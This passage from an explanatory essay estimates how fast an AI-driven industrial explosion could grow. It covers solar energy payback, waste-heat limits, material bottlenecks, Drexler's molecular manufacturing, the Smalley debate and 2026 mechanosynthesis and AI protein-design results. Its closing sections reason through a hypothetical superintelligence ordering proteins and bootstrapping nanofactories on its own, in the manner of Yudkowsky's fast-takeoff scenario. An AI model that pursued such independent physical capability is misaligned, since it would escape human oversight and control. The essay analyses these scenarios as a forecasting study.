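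Electricity supply would also grow slowly. Binder estimates that the wait for industrial equipment ranges from a few weeks for standard machinery to over a year for specialised items. In his model of the changeover, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. He also estimates that a robot needs about 1 kilowatt, so running 4 billion of them constantly would take 4 terawatts (trillion watts), slightly more than the world's average electricity output today. A world that reached 4 billion robots in under four years might not yet have enough electricity to run them all.

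### Energy and waste heat

A reader of Forethought's note objected that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself faster than its panels can supply the energy to make more panels. A panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if nothing else limited growth, a power system made of these panels would need about a week to double, which is less than ten days because the new panels also help make more panels.

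Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because they are built to survive outdoors for decades. In another part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a system for a faster-growing economy. Its panels are thin plastic films that robots unroll on the ground and staple down, and they last only a year. The system, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. After accounting for the factories that make it and the time materials spend in transit, Binder estimates that the system would double in ten days to a month.

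This is much faster than anything in use, and it depends on types of solar cell and battery that no company has yet made at scale. It also covers only energy. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be slower to multiply, because they need longer supply chains.

He also calculated the doubling time if manufacturers used only the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires to make each material. He assumed no storage, no long-distance transmission and no allowance for building factories. If energy were the only limit, a doubling would then take about seven hours. Processing the materials and installing the panels raises this to about 22 hours, partly because panels installed at sunset produce nothing until morning. Thermodynamics therefore doesn't rule out the ten-hour doubling that Vinge's deadline requires, but even under these extremely generous assumptions, doubling takes more than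 twice as long.

The total energy available on Earth also limits growth. Forethought estimates that the world could use a thousand to ten thousand times as much energy as it does now, which allows about 10 to 13 doublings. At one doubling a year, growth on Earth would reach that limit in 10 to 13 years. If the doubling time started at a year and halved after every second doubling, it would reach the limit in just under four years.

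Sunlight might not supply enough power for that much growth. By Binder's figures, his panels would produce 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth, about 330 times the 18 terawatts the world uses now. That is enough for energy use to double a little over eight times. Power for the remaining doublings would have to come from better panels, the oceans or another source, such as nuclear power.

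Nuclear power on that scale would overheat the planet, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels add less heat, since much of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Davidson and Hadshar warn that Earth would become uninhabitable if people produced significantly more energy than the planet receives from the sun, but the heat would cause serious problems at much lower levels of production.

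About 200,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth, and the planet absorbs roughly 70% of it. Earth has to get warmer to radiate extra heat, and its temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it radiates.

| Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Power | Warming if none of it comes from sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 6.6 | 1,800 terawatts | About 1°C |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 18,000 terawatts | About 8°C |
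| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 180,000 terawatts | About 60°C |

These figures leave out greenhouse gases and feedbacks such as melting ice. They suggest that an economy powered by nuclear energy would have to stop growing, or move off the planet, after seven to ten doublings. That is still enough growth to transform the world, so heat limits the eventual size of an industrial explosion much more than its initial speed.

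### The bottleneck objection

Many economists doubt that growth could become explosive, because slow steps would hold it back, as Thorstad described in AI research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these steps weak links. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth through 2023 would not have happened. Machines kept getting better, but most of the benefit came from using them for more tasks.

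Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks can take over the remaining ones. If people still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it runs short of workers. He expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. If people still had to do one task in five, production could grow only fivefold, or a little over two doublings.

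Raw materials can't move from job to job in this way. Oil would run short first. Binder calculates that doubling the economy twice by present methods would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Industry could switch to electricity from solar or nuclear power, but with equipment at the costs expected for 2030, his estimate of the economy's doubling time would rise from under 11 months to around 17 or 18.

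People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. An economy a thousand times as large, built in the same way, would need 800 billion tonnes, but miners could ever find and extract only an estimated 5 or 6 billion. The remaining ore also gets poorer. Below about 0.1% copper, most of the metal is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

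Davidson and Hadshar guess that shortages of this kind won't stop an industrial explosion, though they think the question needs more research. They argue that shortages have never limited economic growth for long, because people have used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved their mines. Experts have often wrongly predicted that some essential resource was about to run out. The human body also shows that something with human physical abilities can be made mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen.

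This reply is convincing for copper. Aluminium is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, and an aluminium cable is thicker than a copper cable that carries the same current but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Binder estimates that motors and transformers wound with aluminium would be about 1.3 times as large and heavy, which most industries could accept.

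But past economies had much longer to adapt. An economy growing at 3% a year has about two decades between doublings to open new mines and redesign products. If it doubled every year, it would have to solve each shortage within months. America's wartime rubber programme did replace a scarce natural material, but Denain and Rivière note that this took four years even with huge government spending. An economy that doubled every year would have grown sixteenfold in that time. A superintelligence might find a substitute in an afternoon, but it would still have to build the plants to make it.

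## Whether molecular manufacturing is physically possible

Even if robots did all the work, ordinary factories would take about a year to double. The fastest scenarios, such as Yudkowsky's race in *Total Nano Domination* and Anissimov's nanofactories, rely on molecular manufacturing instead. The idea comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who presented it in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), and worked it out in a technical one, *Nanosystems* (1992).

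### Drexler's proposal

Drexler wanted to combine the precision of living things with the strength of engineering materials. Every atom in a protein has a specific position, but proteins are fairly weak and lose their shape if they get too hot. Diamond and metals are strong, but the Foresight Institute explains that manufacturers shape them with far less than atomic precision.

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they collide. Chemists control the result by choosing molecules that react more readily at some sites than at others. In Drexler's method, mechanosynthesis, a machine carries a reactive molecule to one spot on the object it is building. It presses the molecule into place until a bond forms, then pulls back and leaves a few atoms behind. Unwanted reactions should be rare, because the reactive molecule never touches the rest of the object.

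*Engines of Creation* describes "assemblers", hypothetical tiny devices that could do this and also copy themselves. *Nanosystems* describes a nanofactory that could fit on a desk. Conveyors bring small molecules to positioning devices, which join them into parts. Larger devices join those parts into bigger ones, until the product is big enough to hold. Computers control every step, and none of the devices moves around freely. A nanofactory could also build another nanofactory. In a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-maker, Drexler stressed that people should not confuse the abilities described in the two books.

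Molecular manufacturing would be fast because its moving parts would be small. Parts a million times smaller can repeat their movements a million times as often. An arm one metre long whose hand moves at one metre a second takes about a second to swing through its own length. An arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, takes about a millionth of a second. Each swing carries much less material, but the arm is lighter in the same proportion, so if the large arm takes 12 days to move its own weight in parts, the small one takes about a second.

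*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes Drexler's outline of a factory that makes a one-kilogram object from small organic molecules in about an hour. If the factory also weighs a kilogram and can make all its own parts, the number of factories doubles every hour. One factory becomes about a tonne of factories after 10 hours, and about a million tonnes after 30. This is fast enough even for Vinge's 100-hour takeoff.

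A kilogram of carbon contains about 50 million billion billion atoms. Drexler expects each device to perform about a million steps a second. If each step adds one atom, the factory needs about 14 million billion devices working at once to make a kilogram in an hour. If the factory itself weighs a kilogram, each device, with its share of the conveyors, computers and walls, can weigh no more than about 3.6 billion carbon atoms.

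In *Architectural Considerations*, Hall imagines an even faster machine, a "molecular mill" of ten billion atoms that takes a thousandth of a second to make as many parts as it contains. He was looking for an extreme case. The mill is also a special-purpose machine, so a factory would need many different mills to copy itself.

The need for energy would slow this growth. Even in Binder's most generous calculation, solar power allows a doubling only every seven hours, so nanofactories that double every hour would have to run on fuel or existing power stations.

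Smaller living things also reproduce faster, but the advantage is less than Drexler's argument suggests. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, their reproduction time rises with the fourth root of their mass. An organism a million times shorter weighs a billion billion times less, so by this rule it reproduces about 32,000 times as fast, rather than a million times. Machines may not follow the same rule, since they don't have to mature before they can reproduce.

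### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of Drexler's idea was Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", as the Foresight Institute quotes him. He argued that to control a reaction, a machine would need a finger for each atom around the reaction site. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and the finger couldn't let go.

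Two years later the two men exchanged letters in a chemistry magazine, and Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms together. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers.

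Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water. Water-based chemistry can't make silicon crystals, steel or copper, so it can't make a radio or a laser. If Drexler's machines worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries.

Drexler answered that nanofactories contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would replace the liquids and random collisions of ordinary chemistry. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without help from living things, and precise positioning would let them arrange such materials in complicated ways.

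In the final letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together causes a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. All the atoms involved have to move in the right way, and a robot arm controls only a few of their movements. He thought the reactions that work reliably under mechanical control would probably make up "a very, very short list".

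Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley's last objection is harder to answer. They couldn't determine how long the list was by exchanging letters, and very few relevant experiments had been done at the time.

### Heat and stickiness

The physicist Richard Jones argued in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (2008) that engineers can't assume machines of familiar design will still work when they are a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across.

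Heat and the attraction between surfaces affect molecular machines much more than large ones. Water molecules at room temperature move at about 600 metres a second and constantly hit anything in the water. These collisions have no noticeable effect on a bridge, but they make a molecular machine shake and bend. Surfaces also attract each other when they are very close. An object a million times shorter than another of the same shape has a million times as much surface relative to its volume, so tiny parts tend to stick together, and passing molecules could clog the gears.

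Cells use random motion to bring molecules together and stickiness to hold the ones that fit. Jones therefore expected advanced nanotechnology to use soft machines like those in cells, and said nobody knew whether complex, rigid ones could survive at that scale. He thought that if rigid machines worked only in a vacuum at low temperatures, their economic importance would be "virtually nil".

This last claim goes too far. Chip factories also do some of their most important work in a vacuum, and the chips are useful outside it. Drexler's machinery would run in a vacuum sealed inside the factory. Having to keep the machinery extremely cold would be a bigger problem, because every reaction gives off heat.

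Jones's argument is stronger against nanobots that have to work in the open, such as Freitas's self-copying machines that spread across the Earth. In *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones considers such "grey goo" scenarios probably wrong. But he wrote in his book *Soft Machines* that he did not think Drexler's approach "fundamentally contradicts any physical laws", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology*.

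### The 2006 assessment

The US Congress asked the National Research Council for an independent opinion, published as *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. It compared his work with Tsiolkovsky's paper on rockets, which came decades before spaceflight.

The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate and efficient such systems would eventually be, or what range of reactions they could perform. The one-hour doubling time depends on these properties.

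It raised errors as a particular concern. Even if each step almost always works, a product that takes enough steps will probably contain a mistake. Cells and factories deal with this by checking and sorting parts along the way, and a nanofactory would have to do the same.

The committee also pointed out that a computer model can show a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. Drexler's designs need tools that don't exist yet, and making those tools would require similar tools. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. Some supporters also wanted more detail. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a proposal for how such a factory might work, says that earlier designs, including Drexler's, were not detailed enough for anyone to estimate how difficult they would be in practice.

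### What living cells prove

Self-copying molecular machinery is possible, because every living cell contains it. An *E. coli* cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it kept doubling every 20 minutes and the food never ran out, its descendants would weigh a tonne after 60 doublings, or 20 hours.

In practice the food runs out almost immediately. Organisms that live on sunlight, air and minerals are a better comparison for a factory that starts from raw materials, and they tend to multiply more slowly. The fastest duckweeds, tiny floating plants, take more than a day to double.

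Cells make wood, bone and silk, but not computer chips or jet engines, so they don't show that molecular machines can make whatever a designer wants. Smalley overstated the need for water, though. The National Research Council notes that the protein complex that releases oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in a watery environment, and that some enzymes work at temperatures and pressures far outside the normal range for life. But those are still soft proteins, and no organism contains the dry, rigid machinery described in *Nanosystems*. Evolution never produced a steam engine either, so this absence is only weak evidence that such machinery is impossible.

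Cells are also weak evidence for Drexler's speeds. A bacterial ribosome adds roughly 20 amino acids a second to a protein, while his devices would perform a million steps a second. A ribosome also can't copy itself; only the whole cell can. The ribosome's RNA and 55 or so proteins will assemble themselves in a test tube, but other ribosomes have to make the proteins first.

### Building with single atoms

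In 2026 a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, reported some of the experiments that the debate had lacked. Freitas and Merkle are among the researchers. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed carbon atoms on silicon two at a time:

1. They scattered tool molecules over a flat piece of silicon. Each usable tool stands upright on three legs and holds a pair of carbon atoms, capped with an iodine atom.
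2. Above the tools they positioned a silicon chip with a coating of hydrogen, and removed two hydrogen atoms from the place where they wanted the carbon.
3. They knocked the iodine off one tool with a higher voltage, which left the carbon pair ready to react.
4. They turned the voltage off and moved the chip towards the tool, slightly closer on each attempt, until a bond formed. When they pulled the chip away, the carbon stayed on it.

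The first pair of carbon atoms landed in the intended spot in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). Three harder steps, which added a second pair beside the first and then lengthened both into chains of four atoms, worked 84% to 97% of the time. The largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms.

These results count against Smalley's prediction that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction. The researchers used a simple back-and-forth movement in a vacuum, with no enzyme, and usually got the intended reaction. But only a few reactions are reliable so far, mainly adding carbon pairs and removing single atoms of hydrogen or silicon.

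The success rates are also too low for complicated products. The whole four-step sequence would succeed about 70% of the time. If every step worked 93% of the time, a hundred steps in a row would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. One part in Hall's mill contains 10,000 atoms, or 5,000 pairs. To have an even chance of building it perfectly, a machine could make only about one mistake in 7,000 steps, unless it could find and repair its mistakes.

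Some repairs are already possible. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports removing about ten silicon atoms in sequence to make an L shape, and picking off a stray atom left by an earlier step. The experiments ran at −196°C, which is much easier to maintain than the −269°C used in the carbon experiments.

A nanofactory is still a very long way off. If one of these instruments placed a pair of carbon atoms every second, it would need about 800 million billion years to build a kilogram of material. Each carbon transfer also uses up a tool molecule that chemists made by ordinary methods, so the equipment can't make its own tools, let alone copy itself.

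AI may speed up this kind of work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US has developed an AI system that can move individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision.

### Building with DNA and proteins

Other researchers start with the soft materials that Jones preferred. In DNA origami, short strands of DNA fold a long one into a chosen shape. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) describes a review of the field, which has progressed from fixed shapes to devices that can move. According to the review, the technique's use is still limited because the structures are not stable enough and are hard to make in quantity.

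Researchers can also modify the machines in cells. By 2006, according to the National Research Council, they had engineered a rotating protein motor that stopped when they added zinc and started again when they removed it. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) lists artificial molecular machines among the foundations that now exist, but calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

Proteins matter most for a hard takeoff because Yudkowsky suggested them as the material for an AI's first tool. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the laboratory test results.

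GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then worked out the amino acids and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (about 11%) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target. RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, though that was a separate test. Changing existing proteins was easier. When GPT-6 redesigned the binding parts of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 of 182 versions (70%) attached to their targets.

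It is remarkable that a general-purpose model can design proteins that attach to something. But such a protein is more like a piece of tape than a robot arm. To build a molecular factory, an AI would also need proteins that move, carry the right molecules, cause the right reactions and work together.

| System | Where it works | What it can make | Does it copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living cells | Mostly in water | Proteins and materials such as wood, bone and silk | Yes, in as little as 20 minutes |
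| DNA origami | Mostly in water | Tiny shapes and simple moving devices | No |
| AI-designed proteins | Mostly in water | Nothing yet; the tested designs only attach to a target | No |
| Mechanosynthesis in 2026 | In a vacuum, at −196°C or below | Patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms, or gaps of about ten silicon atoms | No |
| Drexler's nanofactory | In a vacuum inside the factory | A wide range of strong, precise objects | In theory, in about an hour |

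### From a design to a working tool

A superintelligence with a workable nanofactory design would still have to build the first factory with equipment that can't do mechanosynthesis on any useful scale. Jones calls this a "huge gap" in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his own site, and notes that even supporters disagree about how to cross it. Drexler prefers to start with soft, biological machines, though it is unclear how they would lead to hard ones. Freitas and Merkle favour a more direct route, like the one CBN is now trying.

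Drexler told Smalley that molecular manufacturing would take several stages to develop. People would first use self-assembly to make molecular machines that work in liquid, then use those machines to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then use that control to build better machines. Each stage would need experiments unless simulations were good enough to replace them.

CBN's results suggest that simulations could replace some experiments, but not all. When the chip pulls away from the tool, the carbon pair can stay with either one, depending on which bond breaks. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the tool's bond was slightly stronger, at 5.200 electronvolts (a unit of energy) compared with 5.139 for the chip's, but in practice the tool's bond usually broke. The calculated strengths differ by only about 1%, and common methods of calculation can easily be wrong by more than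 that.

The calculations were more useful when the difference was large. On bare silicon, the same kind of tool left its carbon behind in only 54% of attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom off the chip instead. Blue and colleagues wanted a tool that would always remove silicon, so they changed the tool's legs and replaced a germanium atom in it with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of the bond to 5.488 electronvolts. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. That doesn't rule out a failure rate of almost 2%, so proving that a tool is reliable enough for a factory would take many thousands more attempts, or a very trustworthy simulation.

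A superintelligence could therefore choose reactions that strongly favour one outcome, much as Drexler suggested when he told Smalley to pick different conditions if the first ones failed. It might also invent more accurate simulations. But a simulation needs to start from the right facts, and some of those are specific to the equipment. For example, some of CBN's tool molecules land the wrong way up, and the researchers have to look for ones that landed correctly.

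Low success rates need not cause much delay, because an AI can test many designs at once. Suppose a tool needs ten new proteins, and each design has an 11% chance of working. If the AI makes one design for each protein, the chance that all ten work is about one in four billion. If it orders a hundred designs for each, a thousand in total, it will almost certainly find a working design for every protein in a single round of testing.

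The delay comes from steps that must happen in order. The AI can't test whether ten proteins work together until it has found all ten, and it can't use the finished tool to build a better one until the tool works. Suppose there are five stages, and each round of ordering and testing takes three days, as in Yudkowsky's example. The AI would have its first nanofactory after two months if each stage needs 4 rounds, or after about 20 months if each needs 40, and the factories could begin to double every hour only after that.
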